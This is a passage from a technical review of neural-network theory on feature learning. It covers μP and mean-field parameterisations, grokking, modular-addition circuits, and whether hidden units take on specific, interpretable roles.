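As in the earlier worked example, the shifts all push the output in the same direction, so 10,000 shifts of size 1, multiplied by weights of size 0.01, change the output by 100. To prevent such a large change, the learning rate has to fall to 1/n, which moves the activations by only 0.01.

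Dividing the output by √n removes the conflict, since a learning rate that doesn't depend on n then moves both the activations and the output by about 1. The gradient reaching the first hidden layer is so small that the layer's activations would move by only about 1/n, so μP also multiplies that gradient by n, without changing the initial weights the layer applies.

With both changes, every layer moves as much as stability allows, hence the name. Yang and Hu prove that no other stable training process in the family has this property. Without it, some layers may learn features while others stay frozen at their random starting weights. Yang and Hu also trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/n under the standard parameterisation but stayed constant under μP. This lets engineers using μP tune the learning rate on a narrow network, which takes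 less compute, and reuse it on a wide one.

Mean-field scaling can't be extended to deep networks just by giving every layer after the first a factor of 1/n, as Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021) showed in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*. A sum of n terms of size 1/n with random signs is only about 1/√n, so at a width of 10,000 the signal shrinks a hundredfold at each such layer. In the infinite-width limit, a network with four or more layers of weights starts at a point where all the gradients are zero, and with constant learning rates it either stays there or explodes. Starting weights with a nonzero average avoid this, but then all the weights in a middle layer receive the same update, which is close to the symmetry problem that random starting weights are meant to solve. Using a very large learning rate for the first step alone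 works better, and Hajjar and colleagues proved that the result is equivalent to a modified form of μP. In μP itself, the middle layers keep the random weights of size 1/√n that carry the signal, and only the output layer starts at 1/n.

### Very deep networks

Depth raises a similar choice of scale, and the arithmetic is the same as for width. Many deep networks add each layer's output to a running total, called the residual stream, and these outputs need to be multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the number of layers L grows. A factor of 1/√L keeps the sum of L random outputs at a steady size. But if training shifts all the outputs in the same helpful direction, the shifts add up, and each output has to shift by only about 1/√L to change the total by about 1. In a network of 100 layers, that is a shift of 0.1. With a factor of 1/L, each output has to shift by about 1 to have the same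 effect.

In *Don't Be Lazy*, Dey and colleagues (2025) proposed CompleteP, a parameterisation that uses the factor 1/L to keep every layer of a deep transformer out of the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two factors. They consider it unsettled which of the two limits is more important to study.

### Word embeddings at infinite width

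Yang and Hu tested their theory on Word2Vec, an early method for representing each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. In the version they used, a network with one hidden layer predicts a missing word from the words around it, and the hidden activations for a word are its embedding. The network had no activation function, because the μP limit of a nonlinear network soon requires too much computation as training goes on. The limit of a linear network with one hidden layer is equivalent to a finite linear network with a special starting point, so they could train it on real text.

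The embeddings were scored on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?" The answer is the word whose embedding has the largest inner product with the vector *man* − *woman* + *queen*, where each word stands for its embedding. Both training sets came from Wikipedia.

| Training text | Words in vocabulary | Width 256, μP | Width 1,024, μP | Infinite width, μP | Infinite width, NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
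| text8 | 71,291 | 41.6% | 42.6% | 43.3% | 0% |
| fil9 | 142,276 | 54.2% | 55.7% | 56.5% | 0% |

Yang and Hu derived the zeros from the theory. If the embeddings never change from their random starting values, the answer to every analogy is a random word from the vocabulary. They also plotted the embeddings of US states and large US cities along their two main directions of variation. Cities and states are scattered at random in the NTK limit, but form separate groups in the feature-learning networks, more clearly at infinite width than at a width of 64.

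A second experiment tested whether networks could recognise five new handwritten characters from one example of each, after training on many similar tasks. The linear μP limit again did much better than the kernel limits, including those of ReLU networks, so on this task learning features helped more than having a nonlinear activation function.

### What "feature learning" means in these theorems

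The formal definition of feature learning is narrower than the name suggests. A parameterisation admits feature learning if the root-mean-square change in the last hidden layer's activations does not shrink to zero as n grows. This need only hold for some choice of loss, learning rate and training data, at some step and on some input. By the theorem, this condition is equivalent to the feature kernel changing in the same sense. Simon and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how to define feature learning, though all accept that the activations must at least change.

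The theorem guarantees only that the change in activations won't disappear as the network widens. The change can still be small, because the definition of feature learning concerns how it scales with width. In the teacher–student experiment with 200 units described earlier, the student with nα = 30 trained lazily. If we widened it while holding nα at 30, its activations would move by the same small amount at every width, so it would count as feature learning.

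The root-mean-square also doesn't show how the change is divided among units, which interpretability researchers would care about a great deal. It equals 1 both when every activation changes by 1 and when one unit in a hundred changes by 10 while the rest don't change.

The definition also doesn't require that there be a feature to learn. The one-step calculation satisfies it, even though the dataset is a single example with an arbitrary label. With 100 input dimensions, that step turns an active unit's weight vector by about 6° towards or away from the training input, depending on the sign of the unit's output weight, so the vector still points almost exactly in its random initial direction. A unit's activation can therefore change by order 1 while the unit still fails the alignment test.

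### Units as draws from a learned distribution

The infinite-width limit also has something to say about individual units. With α = 1/n and a learning rate of n, a training example x with error e changes a unit's weights according to

a → a − e φ(w·x) and w → w − e a φ′(w·x) x.

At infinite width the error e no longer depends on the random draw of starting weights, because it comes from an average over infinitely many units. Each unit's own starting weights then determine its path through training. Since the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the trained weights are also independent draws from one distribution, which training has changed. Connections between hidden layers complicate the calculation in deeper networks, but Yang and Hu show that the activations in a layer still behave roughly like independent draws after any fixed number of steps.

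For example, the mean-field step above switched off about 17% of the units. A different random start would switch off different units, but the share would typically change by only about 0.4 percentage points. The theory predicts this share but not which units are switched off.

If units acquire roles in this limit, those roles therefore belong to clusters in the distribution. Suppose training gathers 40% of the units around one useful feature, each with an output weight of 1 and a mean squared activation of 1. A network of 10,000 units then has 4,000 nearly interchangeable copies. Once the output weights have settled, removing one copy raises the loss by 0.000000005, while removing all 4,000 raises it by 0.08. A single unit may pass the alignment and selectivity tests, but it cannot pass the removal test, because its share of the output is 1/n.

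The hidden units may not form clusters. In the Word2Vec network, the starting weights are Gaussian, and every later weight in the infinite-width limit is a fixed linear combination of them, so the distribution of units stays Gaussian throughout training. The difference between a unit's average responses to cities and to states varies randomly around zero, so most units prefer one kind of place slightly and a few prefer it strongly. The embeddings still separate cities from states, but they do so along a direction that combines many units, not through a separate group of city units.

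Networks of practical size seem to agree with the limit much as this picture predicts. Atanasov and colleagues trained image classifiers and a language model at several widths under μP. Above a certain width, the networks had nearly the same loss curves and outputs on individual test examples. Their feature kernels and histograms of pre-activations also matched. A histogram records how many units have each value but not which units, so the match is between whole populations of units.

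The picture becomes less reliable when a role needs only a tiny share of the units. If one unit in a thousand belongs to a cluster, a network of 10,000 units should contain about ten units from that cluster. A network of 1,000 should contain one on average, and if the units were still independent draws, 37% of random starts would produce none.

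## Do units take on specific roles when a network learns features?

Some hidden units take on specific roles, and in certain tasks all of them do. The clearest evidence comes from tasks where researchers know what a useful unit would look like, such as copying a teacher network, predicting values in clustered data and modular addition.

### Students that copy their teachers

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla (1995) worked out how a student network with three hidden units learns from a teacher network with three. The units have an S-shaped activation function, and the teacher's weight vectors are at right angles to each other. The output weights are all fixed at 1, so only the input weights are trained.

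At first, all three student units turn towards the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, until each has a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with every teacher unit. The error then stops falling for a long time.

This plateau is unstable. If a student unit overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit than with the others, training strengthens that overlap and weakens the rest. By Saad and Solla's formula, at a learning rate of 0.1 the difference doubles after about 150d training examples, where d is the input dimension. They started with overlaps below 10^-12, so the difference must double about 37 times to reach 0.1. A network with ordinary random weights has overlaps of around 1/√d and would leave the plateau much sooner. Eventually each student unit matches a different teacher unit, and the error falls to zero.

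Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, studied students with more units than their teachers. In one experiment, five student units learned from two teacher units whose labels included some noise. When the output weights were fixed, the three surplus units had nothing to copy and picked up noise, so larger students made larger errors. (Fixed output weights are still common in this kind of theory, for example in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, because they isolate feature learning in the first layer.)

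When the output weights were also trained, all five student units aligned with a teacher unit, two with the first and three with the second. The output weights in each group added up to roughly that teacher unit's output weight. Each group averages several noisy estimates of one teacher unit, so larger students made smaller errors in this case. All five units pass the alignment test, but removing one would do limited damage because the others in its group duplicate it.

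ReLU students did not specialise in this way. Their units partly overlapped with the teacher's units but did not match them one-to-one. Goldt and colleagues attribute this to how easily a different number of ReLU units can reproduce the same sum. But the activation function can't be the whole explanation, since the two-dimensional ReLU students with small starting weights did gather around their teacher's directions.

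### How a small advantage grows

When output weights train as well, units can also come to differ because they grow at different speeds. *Alternating Gradient Flows* analyses this for networks with small starting weights. While every unit's weights are small, the network's output is close to zero, so each unit responds to the same errors and trains almost independently of the others.

Let θ_i be the list of all of unit i's weights, both input and output. Its utility U_i is the average product of two numbers: the unit's output when θ_i is rescaled to length 1, and the amount by which the network's output falls short of the correct answer. A unit has a high utility if it already points in a direction that would reduce the error. For a ReLU unit with learning rate η,

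d‖θ_i‖/dt = 2η U_i ‖θ_i‖.

The unit also turns towards directions with higher utility. If we ignore the turning, its length grows exponentially at a rate that depends on its alignment.

For example, suppose two units have utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, both start at length 0.001, and η = 1. The first reaches length 1 at time 17.3, when the second has only reached 0.03. A unit's contribution to the output scales with the square of its length, so a twofold difference in utility has become a thousandfold difference in contribution. If both units start at length 0.1, the first reaches length 1 much earlier, and its contribution is only ten times the second's. Small starting weights therefore give the faster-growing unit more time to pull ahead, much as in the diagonal linear network, but here the units can also turn towards features of their own.

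Once a unit is large, it removes part of the error, and the units that are still small turn towards the error that remains. The loss falls in steps, each corresponding to a new feature. *Alternating Gradient Flows* proves that this description becomes exact for diagonal networks as the starting weights shrink to zero, but there is still no general proof.

### Counting specialised units in clustered data

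Abedsoltan and colleagues measured how many units in a larger network specialise. Their data has 25 clusters. Of the 60 input coordinates, 25 identify the cluster, 25 contain the predictive directions and 10 are irrelevant. Within a cluster, the correct answer is a quadratic, cubic, sine or tanh function of the input's position along that cluster's direction, plus a little noise. The network has 4,096 hidden units and trains on 500,000 examples without cluster labels.

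One ReLU unit can both recognise a cluster and help predict its answers. In cluster 7, for example, coordinate 7 is typically about 1 and coordinate 32 predicts the answer. Suppose a unit has a weight of 4 on coordinate 7, a weight of 1 on coordinate 32 and a bias of −3. Its pre-activation is around 1 plus the value of coordinate 32 for inputs from cluster 7, and around −3 plus that value for inputs from other clusters, so it is almost always off for those. All of the unit's input weight lies in the plane for cluster 7, so its specialisation score S is 1. About 99% of its squared activation comes from that cluster, so its selectivity score M is 0.99.

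Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks with four activation functions. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU units compute two weighted sums of the input, pass one through an activation function and multiply the results. Such a unit counts as specialised only if both its weight vectors align with the same cluster. The table gives averages over three random starts and covers only active units. Each unit's score is the size of its output weight times the length of its input weights, and the active units are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total score.

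| Activation | Active units | Specialised (S ≥ 0.9) | Mean M of specialised units | Specialised units with M > 0.5 | Active units that pass both | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.654 | 65.7% | 10% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.442 | 45.7% | 36% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.945 | 95.6% | 42% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.665 | 71.8% | 41% | 0.005 |
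| Random baseline | – | 0% | 0.04 | 0% | 0% | – |

The second-to-last column is the product of the two percentages before it. For all four activation functions, most active units are either not specialised or not mainly selective for their cluster. The ReLU network has the lowest share of active units that pass both tests. It still has the most such units, about 400 compared with 100 to 175 in the other networks, because nearly all of its units stay active.

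Randomly reorienting each trained network's weights 5,000 times never produced as many specialised units as training had.

In two further experiments, with 50 clusters in 40 dimensions and predictive directions that weren't at right angles, the shares were higher for every activation function except SwiGLU. With one predictive direction per cluster, the share of active units that passed both tests was about 22% for ReLU, 49% for GELU and 75% for ReGLU, but it fell to 27% for SwiGLU. With three directions per cluster, it was 95% for ReGLU but only 24% for ReLU. Feature learning therefore doesn't produce a fixed share of such units. The share also doesn't track accuracy closely. With one direction per cluster, SwiGLU had less than half the test error of ReGLU, although far fewer of its units passed both tests.

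### The starting weights in this experiment

Abedsoltan and colleagues started every network in these experiments from very small weights. In the ReLU and GELU networks, each unit's input weight vector had a length of about 0.001, and its output weight had the same magnitude with a random sign, so the start was balanced. The output multiplier was 1,024/4,096, or 0.25. Multiplying this by the width and the square of the weight vector's length gives about 0.001, far below the crossover to lazy training at around 1.

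The experiment used six learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, but only one initialisation scale. It therefore shows that many units specialise after a small initialisation, but not whether they would also do so after a large one.

Their theory also assumes small starting weights. For a related task with a cubic target, they prove that if these weights are small enough, every ReLU unit aligns as closely as we like with a single cluster's plane early in training. The result covers only the stage when the network's output is still close to zero and the units barely affect each other, which may be one reason only 16% of active ReLU units were specialised at the end of the experiment. It also covers only alignment, so a unit aligned with one cluster's plane might still respond to many clusters.

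Abedsoltan and colleagues removed units only in bulk. When they deleted all the inactive units from the ReLU network, its test error rose from 0.054 to 0.085, and refitting the output weights of the remaining units brought the error back to 0.054. The active units are therefore sufficient as a group, but the test doesn't show whether any particular specialised unit is necessary.

### What the network gains

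Specialised units may let a network learn from less data when different features matter for different inputs. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared their networks with the Recursive Feature Machine, a kernel method that learns which input directions affect the answer and stretches the data along them. With one or two clusters, the networks and the Recursive Feature Machine did about equally well. But the Recursive Feature Machine stretches every input in the same way. With 50 clusters, nearly every direction matters for some cluster, so stretching the data gives little advantage over an ordinary fixed kernel, and the networks outperformed both methods.

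Abedsoltan and colleagues also fitted a separate kernel predictor to each cluster, using the true cluster labels. With enough data, the networks outperformed the predictors with fixed kernels and came close to those whose kernels learned features. The hidden layer also contained usable information about the clusters. When they grouped inputs by which ReLU units contributed most to the output, kernel predictors fitted to those groups did better than a single predictor fitted to all the data.

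They prove a version of this advantage for K clusters when each input reveals exactly which cluster it belongs to. A network can learn the task with on the order of K^7 examples, but no number of examples that grows as a fixed power of K is enough for a fixed kernel or the Recursive Feature Machine. The proof constructs a network from specialised units and considers the best possible fit under a limit on weight size. It therefore shows that specialised units are enough to gain the advantage, but not that gradient descent finds them.

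### Units that represent a single frequency

In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 15 + 10 = 2 modulo 23. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 ReLU units on all pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. Each unit has one input weight for each number and one output weight for each possible answer.

After training, each unit's weights form a wave when plotted in numerical order. The input weight for the number j is close to

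A cos(ωj + s), with ω = 2πk/23,

where k is the frequency, A the height of the wave and s its phase, or horizontal shift. All 512 units have a single frequency each, and together they cover all 11 possible frequencies.

A little trigonometry shows why waves are useful. For the numbers x and y, the unit adds two input weights, which gives

2A cos(ω(x − y)/2) cos(ω(x + y)/2 + s).

If the activation function squares the unit's input, it produces a term in cos(ω(x + y) + 2s), which depends on the sum x + y. The unit's output weight for answer j is proportional to cos(ωj + 2s). Multiplying the two cosines gives a term in cos(ω(x + y − j)), which is largest when j is the correct answer. The other terms are phase-dependent errors that mostly cancel when units with the same frequency have evenly spread phases.

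The network had ReLU units, but they work in much the same way as squaring units. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring after training, accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing it with cubing reduced accuracy to 3.6%, roughly chance level, because flipping the sign of an input also flips the sign of its cube, so cubing lacks the symmetric part that the calculation needs.

For an idealised network with squared activations, He and colleagues derived the final scores exactly. When the network adds 3 and 5 modulo 23, the scores are proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer (8), 4.75 for each of the wrong answers 6 and 10 (twice the two inputs), and −1 for every other answer. The correct answer scores highest only because the network combines the outputs of many imperfect units.

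These units pass an alignment test in which the features are waves, and their roles are easy to describe mathematically. But a selectivity test for units specific to one answer would not detect those roles, because each unit responds to many different sums. Removing a single unit would probably also do little damage, since about 46 units share each frequency on average.

### How the waves emerge

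*Alternating Gradient Flows* explains why the weights of small units form waves. It proves that, in a network with squared activations, the weights with the highest utility form a pure wave at the strongest frequency in the encoding of the numbers. Units therefore tend to align with this frequency while they are still small. Once a group of units has grown and fitted that frequency, the remaining units have the highest utility at the next strongest one.

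A frequency's maximum utility is proportional to the cube of its strength. In one experiment, the encoding contained three frequencies with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, so the maximum utility of the first was 8 times that of the second and 64 times that of the third. A network with 18 units learned the frequencies from strongest to weakest, and its units ended up in groups, each group with a single frequency.

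He and colleagues gave every number its own input, which makes all frequencies equally strong, so the outcome depends on the random starting weights. They show that all the frequencies within a unit grow at the same time, but one that starts with an advantage in size and phase grows ever faster until it dominates.

### Generalisation long after memorisation

A network trained on only part of the addition table often fits the training pairs quickly but learns to answer the unseen pairs much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain it as a shift from lazy training to feature learning, in which the network first fits its training data with hidden units that have barely changed and only later develops features that generalise.

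They tested this on a task simple enough to analyse. The network is

f(x) = α Σ φ(w_i·x), with φ(h) = h + ½εh²,

where all output weights are 1 and ε is a constant. The correct answer is ½(β·x)² for a fixed direction β. Kumar and colleagues varied the output multiplier and adjusted the learning rate so that early training went at the same speed. Larger multipliers lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and small ones eliminated it. As the multiplier grew very large, the network approached its linearisation and generalised poorly even at the end of training.

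The starting kernel explains the delay. Its eigenvalues are 1/d for linear functions of the input and 2ε/d² for quadratic ones, so with d = 100 and ε = 1, a lazy network learns linear patterns 50 times as fast as quadratic ones. But the correct answer has no linear part, so the network fits its training examples with patterns that don't generalise. The test loss therefore rises at first, then falls when the input weights align with β.

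When this model generalises late in training, its units all align with the right feature, β, instead of taking different roles. The test error reaches zero when the average of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ is a suitable multiple of ββᵀ and the input weights average to zero. The first condition can hold only if every w_i lies along β, because any component perpendicular to β would add a positive amount to the average that the other units could not cancel.

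Grokking also requires a suitable amount of data. A kernel needs on the order of d² examples for this task, while a network that learns features can learn it from on the order of d. Between these two amounts, a network that starts in the lazy regime predicts poorly at first but can improve later by learning features. With far more data, training and test loss fall together.

In another test, Kumar and colleagues used eigenvectors of the starting kernel as the labels. The network generalised at once when the labels came from the first eigenvector, generalised late (grokked) with the 70th and never generalised with the 100th. Changing the output multiplier also controlled the delay on handwritten digits and in a small transformer trained on modular addition. *Position* (2025) therefore treats grokking as the result of a poorly chosen lazy start, which can be avoided with smaller starting weights,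 a smaller output or larger targets.

### The role of weight decay

A rival explanation of grokking is that the network first memorises its examples using large weights, and weight decay then gradually moves it towards a solution that generalises with smaller ones. Kumar and colleagues found a counterexample in a network with 100 hidden units, which grokked modular addition under plain gradient descent, without weight decay, while the overall size of its weights increased. They argue that earlier researchers linked grokking to large starting weights because such weights make training lazy.

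This shows that weight decay isn't necessary for grokking, but it may still contribute. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it could help push a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the network quickly reaches the lazy solution and weight decay can then start or speed up its slow drift towards one based on learned features. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

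He and colleagues tracked individual units as their network grokked. They trained it on 75% of the addition table with strong weight decay. During memorisation, several frequencies grew in each unit at different speeds, so this stage was not strictly lazy. At this stage, the network could answer an unseen pair such as 3 + 5 only if 5 + 3 was among its training examples. Then the leading frequency in each unit kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay had the most influence and slowly brought test accuracy close to 100%.

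He and colleagues compare this sequence with a framework that Tian proposed in 2025, in which lazy learning is followed by independent feature learning and then interactive feature learning. Their own experiment suggests that a lazy start and weight decay can both matter for grokking. A lazy start delays feature development, while weight decay can clean up features that have already begun to form, leaving each unit with a single frequency.

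## Why can a network learn features and still have units with no clean role?

A hidden layer learns features when its activations, taken together, come to depend on the task. These features can be distributed across the units in many ways, and only some of these arrangements give a single unit a role that a person can name. In the clustered-data experiment, for example, most active units failed the alignment test or the selectivity test.

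### Two layers with the same kernel

Researchers often detect feature learning through a change in the feature kernel, which averages over units and therefore loses information about what each one does. In the earlier example from van Meegen and Sompolinsky, the kernel is the same, up to scale, whether one unit or half the units are active for each class.

Every active unit in that example still responds to just one class. But two layers can also have identical kernels when one has units for single classes and the other has none. Here are the activations of two such layers, with four units each, on inputs from classes A, B and C:

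| Unit | Separate layer (A, B, C) | Overlapping layer (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

In both layers, the kernel is 1/2 for two inputs from the same class and 1/4 for two inputs from different classes, so a linear readout fitted with weight decay makes the same predictions from either layer. Units 1 to 3 have a selectivity index of 1 in the separate layer but only 0.33 in the overlapping layer, where each responds to two classes. A linear readout can still identify class A from the overlapping layer by adding units 1 and 2, subtracting unit 3 and halving the result, which gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

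The kernel does constrain individual units when it is exactly zero between two classes and activations can't be negative, as with ReLU. No unit can then respond to both classes, because the kernel sums the products of each unit's activations, and a sum of non-negative products is zero only if every product is zero.

### Analog, redundant and sparse codes

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky worked out how a task is divided among the units of wide networks with an output multiplier of 1/n. They call the set of classes that activate a unit its code. In their toy task, the inputs are all at right angles to each other and are randomly assigned to three classes, which contain a half, a quarter and a quarter of the examples.

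The theory describes a Bayesian probability distribution over trained weights, rather than a run of gradient descent. The distribution covers all the weights that fit the training data and gives large weights lower probability. Drawing networks from it resembles training for a very long time with weight decay and random noise.

The coding scheme depends on the activation function:

| Activation function | Coding scheme | What the units do in the toy task |
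|---|---|---|
| Linear (none) | Analog | Every unit responds to every class, in varying strength |
| Sigmoidal (S-shaped, from 0 to 1) | Redundant | Large groups of units share the same code |
| ReLU | Sparse | Three of 500 units respond to one class each, and the rest largely ignore the classes |

When all three types of network were trained on the same targets in a two-class version of the task, their coding schemes still differed in the same way, although their kernels looked similar. All three learn features, but only the ReLU network has a unit for each class, and more than 99% of its units have no such role.

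In the sparse code, removing one of the three special units would change the output substantially, whereas in the earlier infinite-width limit each unit supplies only 1/n of the output. The two results are compatible because that limit keeps the dataset and the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, while here the dataset grows with the width. Each special unit has an activation and an output weight of order √n, so their product cancels the output multiplier of 1/n. For n = 500, both are about 22 and multiply to about 500.

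As a rough calculation, suppose that the terms a_i φ(w_i·x) must add up to 500. If 500 ReLU units each have an output weight of 1, an input weight vector of length 1 and an activation of 1, their squared weights total 1,000. A single ReLU unit can produce the same sum with the same total if its output weight, input weight length and activation are all √500. But a sigmoidal activation can't exceed 1, so a single sigmoidal unit would need an output weight of at least 500, whose square is 250,000. Weight decay therefore strongly favours spreading the sum across many sigmoidal units, but it doesn't favour either arrangement for ReLU units, so this doesn't explain why the ReLU networks end up with the concentrated one.

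The codes also depend on the numbers used as labels. For the sigmoidal networks, the target output was 1 for the correct class. When the target for the other two classes was 0.1, some units responded to a single class and others to a pair. When it was 0.5, no units responded to just one class. The units responded to pairs, except for a few that responded to all three classes.

### Symmetry breaking

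The units in this set-up are interchangeable. If two units swap all their weights, the network computes the same function and is equally probable, so reordering the units of any solution gives another solution. Units keep their roles if small changes to the weights can lead from one ordering to another only by passing through very improbable networks.

A linear network can learn features and still have units with no clean role. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky drew successive linear networks from the distribution, each unit's output weights drifted, and so did its class preferences. In the last hidden layer of sigmoidal and ReLU networks, barriers separate the possible assignments of codes to units, so each unit keeps its code. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the rules treat all units alike but any particular network ends up with one assignment.

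A layer can also have a stable set of codes while its individual units have no stable roles. In the first layer of a sigmoidal network with two hidden layers, individual units changed codes during sampling, but the collection of codes stayed the same.

### Codes on real images

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also trained networks on 100 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. The same three coding schemes appeared, and they largely carried over to new images, except for some images in the sigmoidal network. In the ReLU network, three units again responded to one digit each.

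For the photographs in CIFAR-10, they report results only for sigmoidal networks. With 100 training images from three classes, the network had a redundant code on those images but not on new ones, and it generalised poorly. A unit can therefore respond cleanly to certain classes in the training images without having learned anything general about them. With all 50,000 training images, all ten classes and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, accuracy reached 45%, and the code carried over to new images to varying degrees.

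Learning features did little to improve the networks' average predictions. In the linear case, their average prediction was identical to a lazy network's. The feature-learning networks had lower test errors mainly because their predictions varied less from one sampled network to another.

It is unclear how often such codes occur in ordinary training. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found sparse and redundant codes even when they trained without noise. But they used stronger weight decay on the output weights for larger datasets, which is uncommon, and they suspect this is why earlier researchers had not observed the codes.

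### Why single units are special at all

In a linear layer, single units have no special status. Suppose that one unit has an activation of 1 on class A and 0 on class B, and another has the reverse. Rotating the layer by 45° gives activations of (0.71, 0.71) on A and (−0.71, 0.71) on B, so both units now respond to both classes. If W₁ and W₂ are the input and output weights and Q is the rotation, the new weights are QW₁ and W₂Qᵀ. The network computes the same function because

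W₂Qᵀ QW₁ = W₂W₁.

The rotation also preserves the feature kernel and the sum of squared weights, so neither the loss nor weight decay favours the version with clean units.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that if a two-layer linear network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, the data determine its kernel, but determine its units only up to a rotation or reflection. With larger weights, the kernel can vary too. They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They then changed its activations on 1,024 training images so that a plot of them resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

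An activation function that acts on each unit separately breaks the rotation symmetry. In the rotated example, a ReLU replaces −0.71 with 0. The readout for class A, which has weights of (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, then gives 0.5 on class B instead of 0.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether this is why activations tend to line up with single units. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, and applied the activation function along directions that did not match the units. After training, the activations clustered around those directions rather than around the units. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compared ordinary tanh, an S-shaped function applied to each unit, with a version that treats all directions alike. Activations tended to form discrete clusters with ordinary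 tanh but stayed continuous with the other version. The clustering came with somewhat higher reconstruction error, though Bird calls this result preliminary.

The initial weights may also matter. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* finds that in networks trained to sort inputs into two categories, the units' selectivity depends on both the activation function and the initial weights.

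Breaking the rotation symmetry makes single units matter, but it doesn't give each unit a single role. ReLU units allow both the separate and the overlapping layers. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to a network that leave its function intact. In a ReLU network, these changes include duplicating a unit and splitting its output weight between the copies, scaling a unit's input weights up and its output weights down by the same factor, and adding units whose contributions cancel.

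With enough extra units, such changes can make the similarities between test inputs match almost any pattern, as long as no test input is a weighted average or other affine combination of the rest. For ten inputs, it is enough to have 44 units beyond those the function needs. Under certain conditions, requiring the smallest possible weights makes the kernel unique again, but it doesn't fix the number of units. We can replace a ReLU unit with two copies and divide all their input and output weights by √2, which leaves the function, the kernel and the sum of squared weights unchanged.

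### Units that serve several contexts

Mixed units can also arise because they let a network learn faster. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks from small starting weights on a task with three contexts. Given an item and a context, the network had to list the item's properties, some of which applied in every context and others in only one. An engineer designing a network for this task might give each context its own units.

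To find out what the network did instead, they compared it with gated linear networks. A ReLU outputs either its pre-activation z or zero, so φ(z) = gz, where the gate g is 1 or 0. If we specify in advance which units are on for each input, the rest of the computation is linear and the learning curve is much easier to calculate. Any ReLU network has an equivalent gated linear network, but the comparison is useful only if the units share a few on-off patterns.

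On this task, a gated network with four groups of units closely matched the ReLU network's loss and outputs throughout training. One group was on for every input, and each of the other three was on in two of the three contexts, so no unit was specific to a single context.

These groups can still produce an output for one context only. For example, to signal a property that applies only in context 1, the group that is always on can add 1 in every context, while the group that is on in contexts 2 and 3 subtracts 1 there. The trained network balances its groups in a more complicated way, and every group contributes to every output.

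Shared units have an advantage because they grow faster. When the weights are small, a group's contribution grows roughly exponentially, at a rate set by the correlation between its inputs and the correct outputs. This correlation counts only the examples for which the group is on. For a property that applies in all three contexts, a shared group, which is always on, has three times the correlation of a group that is on in one context. By the time the shared group's contribution has grown a thousandfold, the other group's has grown only tenfold.

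Jarvis and colleagues argue that the four-group arrangement learns faster than any other that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can implement on this task. They rule out most alternatives by proof and compare the last two candidates in simulations. Gated networks with a separate group for each context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network's loss curve.

Adding contexts increased the sharing, and with four or five contexts, each context-dependent group was active in all but one. When a second hidden layer was added, the units in the first layer were active for every input and those in the second formed groups similar to those in the network with one hidden layer, so neither layer had context-specific units.

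Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to combinations of variables, and Jarvis and colleagues call this regular form structured mixed selectivity. Training produces the mixture here, and the groups follow the structure of the task, whereas the mixed responses of a lazy network come from random weights.

This result may be compatible with the experiment by Flesch and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. In that experiment, small starting weights led up to about 60% of units to respond in only one context. The task had two contexts, so a group that is on in all but one context would be on in exactly one. However, the tasks differ in other ways, and Jarvis and colleagues tested only three or more contexts.

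### Networks that agree about distances but not units

Small starting weights also make separately trained networks more alike, at least in the distances between their hidden activations. van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, modelled how the hidden activations for two inputs move relative to each other during training. For small starting weights, they predict that

(final hidden distance)² = c × (distance between inputs) × (distance between correct outputs),

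where the constant c depends on how fast the parts of the network before and after the hidden layer learn. Two inputs with the same correct output therefore end up with the same hidden activations. With large starting weights, the final distance depends on the inputs and the random draw, not on the correct outputs.

With fitted learning rates, the theory matched several architectures trained on two examples. For handwritten digits, the predicted and measured distances had a correlation of 0.70, averaged over 50 networks. The correlation fell to 0.51 without pairs from the same class. The theory assumes a very flexible network, and it failed for a two-layer network on a task with only four examples.

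Even when two layers have exactly the same distances between classes, their units may not match. The separate and overlapping layers have identical distances, but none of the four units in the separate layer has a counterpart in the overlapping one.

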